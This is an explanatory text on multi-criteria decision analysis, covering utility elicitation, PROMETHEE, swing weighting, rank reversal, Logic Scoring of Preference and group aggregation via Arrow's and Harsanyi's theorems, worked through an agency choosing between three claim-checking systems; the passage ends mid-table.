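Suppose the caseworker can choose between System B, which will certainly get 94% of cases right, and a new system that will get either 96% or 90% right. The analyst varies the chance of the better result until the caseworker has no preference between the two systems. If 90% accuracy has a utility of 0 and 96% has a utility of 100, the utility of 94% accuracy is that chance expressed as a percentage. A caseworker who gave 94% accuracy a value of 75, and didn't mind risk, would accept the gamble at a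 75% chance. One who gave it the same value but disliked risk might insist on an 85% chance, which would make the utility 85. The extra 10 points come from the caseworker's caution, not from valuing accuracy differently.

The analyst can also fix the chance and ask which certain result, called the certainty equivalent, would be just as good as the gamble. *The Utility of Reliability and Survival* (2009) calls both methods cumbersome, because it is hard to find the exact point of indifference. People may find it easier to choose between one gamble and one sure thing.

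Experts disagree about whether the distinction between value and utility matters in practice. Klimack (2002), in *Robustness of Multiple Objective Decision Analysis Preference Functions*, cites earlier work by McCord and de Neufville in which different ways of asking about gambles should have produced the same utility function, but the results differed from each other by more than value differed from utility. If that were generally true, there would be little point in distinguishing value from utility. Klimack tested this with 20 US Army soldiers, who had to choose a route for moving a unit about 600 miles, considering exposure to enemy artillery, possible ambush sites, remaining fuel and travel time. Here the results of two gamble methods differed from each other by significantly less than value differed from utility. A later article, *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk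 Attitudes*, also found that value and utility were not equivalent in a decision that didn't involve money, and that the two gamble methods gave similar results. It notes that earlier studies of economic decisions had found otherwise, so the type of decision may explain part of the disagreement.

Everyday usage of the term "utility function" is looser. For example, Wohlrab and Garlan use it for a formula they build from direct comparisons of criteria, without asking anyone about gambles.

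### PROMETHEE's preference functions

"Preference function" has another established meaning, which comes from PROMETHEE, a method that Brans and Vincke introduced in *A Preference Ranking Organisation Method* (1985). A value function scores one option at a time, whereas a PROMETHEE preference function takes the difference between two options and returns a number from 0 to 1. Zero means no preference for the first option over the second, and 1 means a strict preference.

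Brans, Vincke and Mareschal (1986), in *How to select and how to rank projects*, describe six types. The simplest gives 1 for any advantage at all. Others ignore small differences, rise in a straight line, go up in steps or follow a smooth bell-curve formula. A popular compromise uses two thresholds. Differences up to $q$ count for nothing, differences above $p$ count in full, and preference rises steadily in between. If $d$ is the first option's advantage,

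$$P(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \le q \\ \dfrac{d - q}{p - q} & \text{if } q < d \le p \\ 1 & \text{if } d > p \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agency sets $q$ at 1 point of accuracy and $p$ at 5.

| Comparison | Advantage in accuracy | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| C over B | 2 points | (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25 |
| B over A | 4 points | (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75 |
| C over A | 6 points | 1 |

In the other direction the preference is 0: nobody prefers A to B for its accuracy.

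The thresholds are in the criterion's own units, which Brans and colleagues consider a great advantage because a decision-maker can set them without learning any theory. The indifference threshold also helps deal with measurement noise. If the agency tests a system on 1,000 claims, chance alone can easily move its accuracy by a percentage point, so it makes sense not to reward such a difference.

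This function doesn't describe the same preferences as the caseworker's value function. In PROMETHEE, a 2-point advantage gives 0.25 wherever it occurs. The caseworker gave 50 points of value to the step from 90% to 92% and only 25 to the step from 94% to 96%. Nor do PROMETHEE's preferences add up as differences in value do. A system at 91% would get no preference over A, and a system at 92% would get none over the one at 91%, but the system at 92% would get 0.25 over A. (In the table, 0.25 and 0.75 happen to add up to 1, but only because of the numbers chosen.)

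The type of preference function can matter a lot. Brans and colleagues give an example with six hydroelectric projects. A difference in construction cost of up to half a billion dollars creates no preference, and one above 5 billion creates full preference. Any difference in the number of villages to be evacuated creates full preference, so evacuating four villages instead of five gets the same preference as evacuating one instead of eight.

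Small errors in the thresholds seem to matter less. Brans and colleagues tested their own method on 21 problems by randomly changing the thresholds within a range of 20%. The new overall rankings had an average correlation with the original ones of 0.98 for the two-threshold type and 0.94 for the type that goes up in steps. The rankings changed more when the criteria disagreed strongly or when differences lay close to a threshold. For example, C's advantage over B is only 1 point above the agency's indifference threshold. If the agency raised that threshold to 2, the preference for C over B would fall from 0.25 to 0.

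### How reliably people answer

The Government Analysis Function says that people who rate the strength of their preferences directly often give different ratings on another occasion, although they tend to repeat the same order. It therefore recommends bisection, which only requires people to say when two steps are equal.

Bisection has its own weakness, because the analyst has to suggest a starting point, which can influence the answer. Sun and colleagues tested this online with people from six European countries who imagined renting a flat. Rents ran from 700 to 1,500 euros a month and commutes from 5 to 20 kilometres. The analyst first suggested low midpoints to one group (860 and then 1,020 euros for rent) and high midpoints to another (1,340 and then 1,180). Participants then gave their own midpoint. On a scale from 0 (the bottom of the range) to 1 (the top), the average for rent was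 0.42 in the low group and 0.49 in the high group, and the average for the commute was 0.40 and 0.45.

The usual consistency check doesn't catch this, because a person can give different sets of answers from different starting points, each perfectly consistent within itself. Sun and colleagues don't claim either group was wrong, since they think people partly construct their preferences while answering.

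The effect is modest. A shift of 0.07 on the agency's accuracy range would move the caseworker's midpoint from 92% to about 92.4%. If the analyst drew straight segments from the new midpoint, B would score 72 instead of 75. This 3-point drop is smaller than the 8-point difference between the caseworker's curve and a straight line.

Sun and colleagues also tried giving no starting point, and giving a low and a high one in turn. These remedies seem to have helped for rent, where the averages were between 0.43 and 0.46. The evidence is less clear for the commute, where the groups given both a low and a high starting point averaged 0.39 and 0.40, about the same as the group given only low ones. Giving no starting point is the simplest remedy and did no worse than the others.

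A larger worry is that many people couldn't do the task. Of the 404 people who finished the questionnaire, the team excluded 84 who gave midpoints outside the range or the same number for all three midpoints. An analyst sitting with a caseworker would notice such answers and explain the question again, but thousands of claimants answering an online survey would not have that help.

Morton and Fasolo review other errors that affect judgements of value. People are often insensitive to scale, and offer similar amounts of money to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. A caseworker could make the same mistake with a rate. Three fewer wrongful denials per 1,000 claims means 30 fewer people wrongly denied each year in an office with 10,000 claims, and 3,000 fewer in one with a million. The analyst should therefore probably state the number of people.

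Answers also depend on what people have now. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between the same two jobs, one with a shorter commute and one with more company. When they imagined already having a very short commute and little company, 70% chose the job with the shorter commute. When they imagined having a very long commute and a lot of company, only 33% did. Caseworkers may likewise judge 94% differently depending on whether it is a gain or a loss from the office's current figure, which the agency still doesn't have.

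People may also contradict themselves when they switch from stating a value to making a choice. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines how noise in the answers bears on such apparent inconsistencies. In one of its tasks, a person states the certain amount they value as much as a 60% chance of 30. Someone might name 15 but then choose the gamble over a certain 16. This could be a momentary slip, so an analyst would do well to ask again before concluding that the person's preferences don't make sense.

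Other methods avoid asking for numbers. In MACBETH, people describe the difference between two options in words, from "very weak" to "extreme", and software calculates scores that fit those descriptions. Morton and Fasolo report early findings that people who are good with words but less good with numbers find this easier, while more numerate people prefer to give numbers.

Analysts can also work backwards from choices between whole options. Greco (2018), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Ordinal Regression and Robust Ordinal Regression*, recommends this because people are more confident making decisions than explaining them. The analyst asks someone to compare a few familiar options, then looks for value functions that would produce the same answers. Usually infinitely many functions fit, so the method needs many comparisons. If the agency knows only that a caseworker prefers C's accuracy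 to B's and B's to A's, B's score could be anything between 0 and 100.

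## Combining preferences on several criteria into one score

System A has the best score on cost and the worst on both other criteria, and System C is the exact opposite. To choose between them, the finance office has to decide how much accuracy, and how many avoided denials, would make up for a higher price. The usual tool is the weighted sum, which *Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness* (2026) describes as still one of the most widely adopted methods. The analyst multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

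$$U(a) = \sum_j w_j \, v_j(a)$$

Here $v_j(a)$ is the score of option $a$ on criterion $j$, $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the finance office gives cost a weight of 0.6, accuracy 0.3 and wrongful denials 0.1.

| System | Points from cost | Points from accuracy | Points from wrongful denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 5 | 55 |
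| C | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

A comes first, and all its points come from its price.

These weights imply how much the office would pay for each improvement. Saving 2 million a year adds 0.6 to the score and six points of accuracy add 0.3, so the office would pay 1 million a year for the six points, or about 167,000 for each. It would also pay about 56,000 for each wrongful denial avoided per 1,000 cases, on top of what it pays for accuracy. System A scores higher because B costs 1 million more and its improvements are worth only about 833,000 to the office.

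### When it is right to add

A weighted sum gives the step from 90% to 96% accuracy the same 30 points whatever else is true of the system. This is why the criteria have to be preferentially independent. With only two criteria, there are no others for a trade-off to depend on, so the theory needs a stricter test. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, explains one called the Reidemeister condition, in which three answers have to predict a fourth. A finance officer might give these answers about cost and accuracy:

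- If the system costs 2 million, going from 90% to 93% is worth exactly 500,000 more.
- If it costs 3 million, the same improvement is worth exactly 400,000 more.
- If it costs 2 million, going from 93% to 96% is also worth exactly 500,000 more.

At 3 million, going from 93% to 96% then has to be worth exactly 400,000. If the officer says 200,000, no weighted sum of scores for the two criteria can reproduce those preferences. A curved cost score can allow for the officer paying less for accuracy when the budget is tighter, so that alone doesn't rule out adding the scores.

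Cooke (2005), in *Stakeholder Preference Elicitation*, argues that real decisions seldom meet the conditions for this kind of model. In Cooke's example, someone would close a dirty factory when unemployment is low and pollution is high, but keep it open when unemployment is high and pollution is low. Cooke calls this eminently reasonable and inconsistent with the theory. The choices are reasonable, but they rule out only linear value functions, not additive models. Adding two curved value functions gives the same choices if extra unemployment does more harm when many people are already out of work, and extra pollution does more harm when the air is already dirty.

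Morton gives a better example. A house buyer would like a park and a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about the pool if there is a park. The buyer really wants somewhere to exercise, so replacing the two criteria with that one solves the problem.

The agency would have the same difficulty if it added a criterion for how quickly it corrects mistakes on appeal. A wrongful denial that lasts a week does much less harm than one that lasts a year, so the value of avoiding a denial depends on the speed of appeals. The agency could instead count the weeks that claimants go without money they are owed, which is the number of wrongful denials times their average length. Health economists also multiply when they calculate quality-adjusted life years, which are the length of a life times a factor for its quality. They do this because, as Morton points out, extending a life by no time is worthless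 however good the person's health.

### Swing weighting

If we set weights by asking the finance office how important each criterion is, people will answer, but their answers won't mean anything definite unless they know how much of each thing is at stake. Morton considers the question "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" ill-formed. A proper question is how much to pay for a safety feature that would save a given number of lives.

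*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a British government guide, makes the same point with the example of a family buying a car. Safety is highly important to the family, but all the cars under review are about equally safe, so safety should get a low weight. The guide treats simple weighting by importance as non-compliant with the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending. Officials may use even properly weighted scores only to narrow a long list, and must then compare the shortlist by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

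Swing weighting is the recommended alternative. A swing is a change from the bottom of a criterion's scale to the top. The analyst asks the finance office to imagine a system that is worst on every criterion, so it costs 4 million, gets 90% of cases right and wrongly denies 8 claims per 1,000.

1. The analyst asks which one swing the office would choose if it could have only one. It chooses the fall in cost from 4 million to 2 million, which gets a rating of 100.
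2. The office would next choose the rise in accuracy from 90% to 96%, and last the fall in wrongful denials from 8 to 2.
3. The analyst asks how much each of these is worth compared with the fall in cost. The office says half as much for accuracy and about a sixth as much for wrongful denials, so they get 50 and about 17.
4. Dividing each rating by the total, 167, gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

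Morton also describes trade-off weighting, which can serve as a check. The analyst offers the finance office two systems, one that costs 2 million and is 90% accurate and another that costs 4 million and is 96% accurate. The office prefers the cheaper one, so the analyst raises its price until the office has no preference between the two. If that happens at 3 million, the whole accuracy swing is worth half the cost swing, which matches what the office said before.

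### How a hopeless bid can change the order

Suppose a fourth supplier offers System D, which costs 8 million, gets 90% of cases right and wrongly denies 8 claims per 1,000. The other three systems are all cheaper and at least as good on everything else, so nobody would buy D. But the agency's cost scale runs from the cheapest system on offer to the most expensive, so adding D moves the bottom of the scale from 4 million to 8 million. B's cost score rises from 50 to 83, and C's from 0 to 67.

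| System | Without D | With D, same weights | With D, weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 82 |
| B | 55 | 75 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 80 | 73 |
| D | – | 0 | 0 |

If the office keeps its weights, the order of A, B and C reverses, although nothing about them has changed. This is a rank reversal, a change in the order of two options caused by something other than those two options.

The weight of 0.6 on cost now represents the value of saving 6 million instead of 2 million. The implied price of a point of accuracy has therefore tripled, from 167,000 to 500,000 a year, although no one at the finance office decided to pay more. To keep the old prices, the weight on cost has to triple to 1.8, while accuracy stays at 0.3 and wrongful denials at 0.1. Dividing by the new total of 2.2 gives weights of about 0.82, 0.14 and 0.05. With these weights, A ranks first again.

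*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces the systematic study of rank reversals to Belton and Gear, who found them in the Analytic Hierarchy Process. In this method, people compare options in pairs, and the results become shares of a fixed total. Adding a dominated option, or a near copy of an existing one, changes the shares and can change the order. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, likewise attributes a reversal in a supplier-selection example to scores being rescaled when the set of options changes.

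The agency can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale before it sees any bids. The Government Analysis Function calls this a "global scale". The finance office would then answer the swing questions about, say, the difference between 2 million and 8 million, and D's arrival would change nothing. It is dangerous to fix the weights in advance but let the bids set the scales, because the office then commits to a weight for a swing whose size it doesn't know. Some price formulas used in public tenders have this problem too.

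### Limiting compensation

The finance office's total lets a low price make up for the worst accuracy and the most wrongful denials on offer. Weighted sums are meant to allow such compensation, but sometimes they allow too much. They can also rule out a balanced option. Morton notes that an option can be undominated and still not rank first under any set of weights. If B were right in only 92% of cases, for example, neither A nor C would dominate it, but no set of weights would put it ahead of both.

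As one remedy, the Government Analysis Function suggests setting a minimum on each criterion and rejecting any option that falls below it before adding up the scores. This is simple, but an option that barely passes can still offset its weakness with high scores elsewhere. Logic Scoring of Preference, which the computer scientist Jozo Dujmović developed for evaluating complex systems, builds the limit into the formula.

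In this method, the evaluator first gives each measurement a number from 0 to 1 for how fully it satisfies a requirement. For example, if less than 8 gigabytes of memory is unacceptable and 32 is as much as anyone needs, 20 gigabytes scores 0.5. The evaluator then combines these numbers a few at a time, working up a tree of criteria, and chooses at each branch how far the inputs have to be good together. The measure of this strictness is andness, $\alpha$. If a rule combines $k$ inputs, and $M$ is its average result when every input is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then

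$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1} - \frac{k+1}{k-1}M$$

For two inputs this is simply $2 - 3M$.

| Rule for two inputs | Average result | Andness | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the higher | 2/3 | 0 | One good result is enough |
| Arithmetic mean | 1/2 | 0.5 | Good and bad offset each other |
| Geometric mean | 4/9 | 0.67 | Imbalance costs points, and a zero is fatal |
| Take the lower | 1/3 | 1 | The worst result decides |

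For a strictness in between, the evaluator blends two neighbouring rules. If rule $p$ has andness $\alpha_p$ and rule $q$ has the higher andness $\alpha_q$, the blended result is

$$\frac{\alpha_q - \alpha}{\alpha_q - \alpha_p}\,(\text{result of } p) + \frac{\alpha - \alpha_p}{\alpha_q - \alpha_p}\,(\text{result of } q)$$

By default, every input to a blended rule is mandatory when the andness is 0.75 or higher, so a zero on any input makes the result zero. Between 0.5 and 0.75, a zero lowers the result without making it zero.

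A separate method combines one mandatory input with one optional input. If the caseworkers considered accuracy mandatory and quick checking optional, the evaluator would take an ordinary mean of the two, then combine that mean with accuracy again under a strict rule. Unacceptable accuracy would make the result zero. Slow checking would lower the result by more than quick checking would raise it.

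The weighted geometric mean is the easiest strict rule to try on the agency's figures. It multiplies scores instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents:

$$U(a) = \prod_j v_j(a)^{w_j}$$

With the original scores, A gets 0 because it has the lowest accuracy and the most wrongful denials, and C gets 0 because it costs the most. B gets about 55 and wins, but only because it is never the worst of the three on any criterion. If another supplier bid 4 million for a system with 89% accuracy and 9 wrongful denials, A would no longer be at the bottom of any scale, and its score would rise from 0 to about 46 without A having improved.

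Multiplying scores gives a result that depends on where each scale's zero is, and the zeros on these scales are arbitrary. A strict rule needs a zero that means "unacceptable", however good the other scores are. Suppose the finance office can't accept a cost of 6 million, accuracy of 80% or 10 wrongful denials per 1,000, and would be fully satisfied with a cost of 1 million, accuracy of 100% and no wrongful denials. These scales cover wider ranges than the old ones, so keeping the same trade-offs between criteria requires weights of about 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06.

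| System | Cost score | Accuracy score | Wrongful denials score | Weighted sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 20 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 50 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| C | 40 | 80 | 80 | 57.5 | 54.2 |

The weighted sum still ranks A first, as it should, because the prices haven't changed. The geometric mean puts B slightly ahead because A is close to the limit on wrongful denials. This time, B's lead reflects what the office said it can accept. System D is ruled out.

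The office should still treat the last column with some caution. In a weighted sum, a weight measures the value of one more point, while in a geometric mean it measures the value of a 1% increase in the score. The office answered a question about points, so it should answer new questions about percentage increases before relying on the geometric mean. It would also have to agree that a score of 80 is twice as satisfactory as a score of 40, which is a stronger claim than saying where zero is. Large evaluations require many more of these judgements, since professional models of this type can have hundreds of inputs and someone has to justify the weights and the andness at every branch.

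Edalatpanah proposes a softer rule, in which a zero on one criterion doesn't make the overall score zero. The formula takes an option's ordinary weighted average, then pulls each of its scores towards that average before adding them up, pulling hardest on the criteria with the least weight. On the agency's original scores, this gives A about 39, B 55 and C 26. A and C no longer score zero overall, but their zeros on individual criteria still come from the bids on offer, so it's still necessary to decide what zero means.

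### Do scores out of 100 share a unit?

In November 2026, Wolfert raised a more basic objection. Putting cost and safety on the same range from 0 to 1 lines up the ends of the two scales, but doesn't show that 0.1 of cost matters as much as 0.1 of safety. The trade-off depends on both the score and the weight, so the same weight can mean different things on different scales. Equally defensible ways of scoring can therefore produce different winners even when no one's preferences have changed, as happened with System D.

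Wolfert's alternative builds on Preference Function Modelling, a theory by Jonathan Barzilai that treats all preference scores as interval scales. Wolfert (2026), in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, turns this into a procedure. For each criterion $j$, the analyst takes the preference scores $p_{i,j}$ of all the options, subtracts their average $\mu_j$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_j$, a measure of how spread out they are:

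$$z_{i,j} = \frac{p_{i,j} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The option with the highest weighted average of these z-scores ranks first. Wolfert argues that this is the only valid way to combine preferences, because it gives all criteria the same zero (the average) and the same unit (one standard deviation).

The procedure does prevent the choice of units from changing the result. In one of Wolfert's examples, an analyst compares two jobs by taking a weighted average of a growth rating and a salary. The winning job changes when the salary is expressed in thousands instead of single units of currency. The z-scores are the same in both cases.

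They don't protect against System D, because the average and the standard deviation come from the options under comparison. With the finance office's weights, the results are:

| System | Three bids | Four bids, including D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| C | −0.29 | 0.62 |
| D | – | −1.37 |

D reverses the order here, just as it did with the stretched cost scale. In *Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with Preference-Guided Metaheuristics*, Timp, Yorke-Smith and Wolfert (2026) acknowledge that the scores depend on the current pool of options. Their software improves a pool of candidate solutions over many rounds, and they consider it mathematically invalid to compare scores between rounds. They therefore put the best solution found so far back into each new pool, so that the software can compare it with the new solutions within the same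 round. A bad option can still change the order of two good ones.

Wolfert could defend the result by arguing that preference is always relative to a context, and that D is part of the context. This is hard to accept when the finance office learns nothing new about A, B or C from D. A better defence is that Wolfert's full method first removes options that somebody finds unacceptable. A price limit of 6 million would exclude D. But if D's supplier cut the price to 5.9 million, D would pass and the scores would be 0.34 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.44 for C, so the agency would buy B because of a bid it was never going to accept.

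The method gives even stranger results with two bids, because the better one on each criterion always gets 1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference. Suppose only A and B bid, and B's supplier cut its price to one unit of currency more than A's. A would still win by 0.2 to −0.2, despite its lower accuracy and extra wrongful denials. The finance office could avoid this by giving cost a tiny weight when the difference in cost is tiny, which is what swing weighting requires.

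In reply, value theorists agree with Wolfert that the scales have no common unit. Morton compares the scales to pounds, euros and dollars, with the weights setting the exchange rates. The finance office sets such a rate when it says that saving 2 million is worth twice as much as six points of accuracy. The scales don't need a common zero, because adding 10 points to every system's cost score raises every total by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. The important difference is that value theory bases the common unit on what the office says it would exchange, while Wolfert's procedure bases it on the spread of the bids. Wolfert says of the average and standard deviation that "they carry no intrinsic preference meaning", so it is hard to see how dividing by the standard deviation could make preferences comparable.

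Some of Wolfert's evidence against weighted sums also assumes the conclusion. In one example, four designs tie under a weighted sum but have a clear order under z-scores, and Wolfert counts the tie as a failure because it differs from the z-score ranking. If the weights matched the trade-offs the decision-maker would accept, a tie would be the right answer. Timp and colleagues report that software guided by z-scores does better than software guided by a weighted sum when stakeholders disagree, on problems that include delivery routes and ship scheduling. But they judge the solutions by their z-scores, so the experiments show only that software guided by z-scores is good at finding solutions with good z-scores.

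Cooke raises a doubt that applies to value theory. If John prefers closing a factory to keeping it open, he will vote to close it, but what would he do differently if he preferred closing it nine times as much? The same doubt applies to questions about the relative size of swings. Trade-off weighting answers it fairly well, because the finance office only has to say when it would be equally happy with either of two whole systems, and an observer could in principle check this by offering it the choice.

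The reply therefore succeeds if the weights come from swings or trade-offs and the criteria are independent enough for their scores to be added. Wolfert's objection still holds against an analyst who automatically rescales everything to 100 and then asks people how important each criterion is. Morton would agree, since he warns that automatic rescaling doesn't represent anyone's preferences.

### How far the ranking survives errors

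Even a well-chosen weight is only approximate, so an analyst should use sensitivity analysis to find out how wrong it could be before the recommendation changes. The British guidance gives an invented example with four options and four criteria. Option A leads Option C by 85 to 78.5 when the weights are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, but C leads by 83 to 82.5 when they are 20%, 60%, 10% and 10%. The other two options stay far behind, so the group only has to discuss A and C.

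The finance office can find the exact turning points by changing the weight on cost while keeping the weight on accuracy at three times the weight on wrongful denials. These figures use the original scales, without D.

| Weight on cost | First choice |
|---|---|
| Above 0.56 | A |
| Between 0.43 and 0.56 | B |
| Below 0.43 | C |

At a weight of 0.6, the office is close to preferring B to A. B would overtake A if the office were willing to pay a fifth more both for a point of accuracy (200,000 a year instead of 167,000) and for avoiding wrongful denials. Officials may find it easier to debate that price than whether a weight should be 0.6 or 0.55.

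Changing one weight at a time can miss combinations of errors, so analysts also change all the weights at once, at random. Suppose each of the office's three swing ratings could be off by up to 20% in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. A would come first about 87% of the time, B about 13%, and C never. Users of Logic Scoring of Preference run similar simulations in which the andness also varies, and report the probability that one system stays ahead of another.

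The results depend on the range the random weights are drawn from. If the agency treated every possible set of weights as equally likely, C would come first 70% of the time, A 21% and B 9%. Much of C's lead comes from being best on two of the three criteria. These percentages are of little use in choosing an option for a finance office that has already said it cares mostly about cost.

The measurements can be wrong as well. Suppose the agency tested A and B on separate samples of 1,000 claims. The measured gap in accuracy is 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. The measured gap in wrongful denials is 3, with a standard error of about 3.6, and is much less certain because the counts, 8 and 5, are small. At the finance office's prices, these errors together leave roughly a 30% chance that B is actually the better choice. Testing each system on 10,000 claims would reduce that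 to about 5% if the measured rates stayed the same.

None of these tests can show that the weights were meaningful. As Wolfert argues, trying slightly different numbers doesn't supply preferences that nobody measured. If the finance office had arrived at 0.6 by rating the "importance" of cost, A could come first at every weight between 0.57 and 0.7 and the agency would still not know how much the office was willing to pay for a point of accuracy.

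## Combining the preferences of several stakeholders

System A came first because of the finance office's weights. Suppose the caseworkers and the claimants answer the same swing-weighting questions, on the original scales. The caseworkers give a weight of 0.2 to cost, 0.6 to accuracy and 0.2 to wrongful denials, and the claimants give weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, in the same order.

| System | Finance office | Caseworkers | Claimants | Average | Lowest score |
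|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 55 | 60 | 53 | 56 | 53 |
| C | 40 | 80 | 90 | 70 | 40 |

Three rules lead to three different purchases. If the finance office decides alone, it buys A. If the agency averages the scores, it buys C. If the agency chooses the system with the highest minimum score, it buys B.

The average gives each group a third of the weight. If the finance office gets more and the other two groups share the rest equally, C ranks first until the finance office has about 65% of the weight, and B ranks first from there to about 89%. A ranks first only above that, when the finance office decides almost alone, so the choice is mainly between B and C.

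Somebody has to set these shares. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues discuss the same problem for AI development in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), and think each group's weight may need to change from one stage to the next. They want the public to set the weights democratically, for instance through a council advised by experts. The council would need its own decision rule, so the same problem would arise there. A council may still help, because people can agree on shares more easily before they know which option the shares will favour.

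### What rankings alone can't do

The agency could ignore the scores and let each group vote. Two of the three groups rank C first, so C beats both A and B by two votes to one.

Voting doesn't always produce a clear winner. Suppose the finance office ranked the systems A, B, C, the caseworkers ranked them B, C, A, and the claimants ranked them C, A, B. Two groups would prefer A to B, two would prefer B to C, and two would prefer C to A. Whichever system the agency bought, two of the three groups would have preferred another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

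The agency's three actual bids cannot produce a cycle. A cycle among three options can occur only if each option is some stakeholder's last choice. B scores at least as well on every criterion as the midpoint between A and C, so no set of weights can rank B last.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem covers every rule that turns people's rankings into a group ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states it, when there are more than two options no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

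- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

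Majority voting fails on social ordering because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, never produces a cycle, but it fails on independence. With three bids, the places are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and C gets 4 points, B gets 3 and A gets 2. Suppose two more suppliers bid, and the finance office ranks both new systems between B and C, while the other groups rank them between B and A. The places are now worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so B beats C by 9 points to 8, although no group has changed how it ranks B against C.

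De Neufville also shows his students a cycle among three voters and concludes that a unique value function for a group is "a pipe dream". The cycle does not prove this. Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule for combining preferences uses only rankings, and scores relax this assumption because they also measure the size of each preference. For example, the claimants prefer C to B by 37 points, while the finance office prefers B to C by 15.

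Arrow left such information out deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". If he was right, scores don't help much, because the economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility still holds for scores if each person's zero and unit can change freely without affecting the result. To escape the theorem, the scores have to be comparable between people in some respect. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider this richer information the most promising way out.

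### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, arrived at a weighted sum of people's utilities without assuming that adding them up is fair. His aggregation theorem is about lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results, such as software that may or may not work. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

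1. The ranking of lotteries from better to worse overall obeys expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk.
2. So does the ranking of lotteries from better to worse for each person.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall.

It follows that a sum can represent the overall ranking:

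$$W(p) = \sum_i a_i \, U_i(p)$$

Here $U_i(p)$ is the expected utility of lottery $p$ for person $i$, and each $a_i$ is a positive number.

The proof starts from the last premise, that two lotteries equally good for each person are equally good overall. The overall value can therefore depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. If we mix two lotteries half and half, each person's expected utility is the average of its values under the two lotteries, and expected utility theory requires the overall value to be the average too. A rule that meets this requirement for every mixture must be a weighted sum.

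Some people have disputed the premises. Suppose the scores in the agency's table were utilities. A coin toss between A and C would then give each group an expected 50 points, which some people would consider fairer than buying C. But if the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory, it can't place a toss between two options above both of them, even if the toss is fairer. Greaves cites Peter Diamond and Sen among those who doubt that the overall ranking should obey the theory.

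The premise about agreement is weak when people agree for incompatible reasons. The finance office might like a system because it expects the system to replace caseworkers, while the caseworkers might like it because they expect to keep their jobs. One of them is wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence that the system is better. Greaves reports a similar objection from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who would defer to people about their tastes but not about matters of fact.

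Another dispute is about the utilities that Harsanyi's theorem adds up, which come from choices between gambles. Sen and John Weymark object that these utilities needn't measure well-being, so the theorem doesn't show that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Greaves replies that words like "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory supplied one. On this view, Harsanyi didn't miss some other quantity, and the disagreement is only about what "well-being" means.

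This reply seems reasonable, but it doesn't yet justify the agency's average. The agency's scores describe preferences under certainty, so it would have to ask its gamble questions before it could appeal to the theorem. The theorem also doesn't determine how large each $a_i$ should be. Greaves treats that as a separate issue, and for the agency it is the more important one.

### Comparing one person's points with another's

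A score of 100 points means "the best on every criterion" for both a finance officer and a claimant, but the swing questions don't show whether the difference between the best and the worst matters equally to them.

Some economists, like Arrow, think comparisons of utility between people are meaningless. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends them on grounds of common sense, theory and practice. He uses Francis Edgeworth's idea that the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive could serve as a common unit. Harsanyi holds that the more we know about the people involved, the less the weights given to their preferences rest on value judgements.

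A claimant who loses a benefit may be unable to pay the rent, while nobody in the finance office loses any personal income if the agency buys C. Facts like these give us some idea of who has more at stake, but not exactly how much more.

The agency doesn't need an exact ratio. C has the highest total unless one of the finance office's points is worth at least about 3.8 of anyone else's, which is the 65% share expressed as a ratio. Anyone who argues for B based on total points has to defend a ratio at least that high.

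Some analysts avoid the question by stretching each person's scores so that the favourite option gets 100 and the least favourite gets 0. This gives the finance office more weight, because its original scores for the three systems differed by only 20 points while the claimants' differed by 80. As a result, C's lead over B in the average score falls from 14 points to just over 1. The stretched scores also depend on which systems are for sale, and this dependence caused the trouble with System D.

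### Comparing the rules

| Rule | First choice | What must be comparable between groups | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | C | The size of a point | One group's large loss can disappear in the total |
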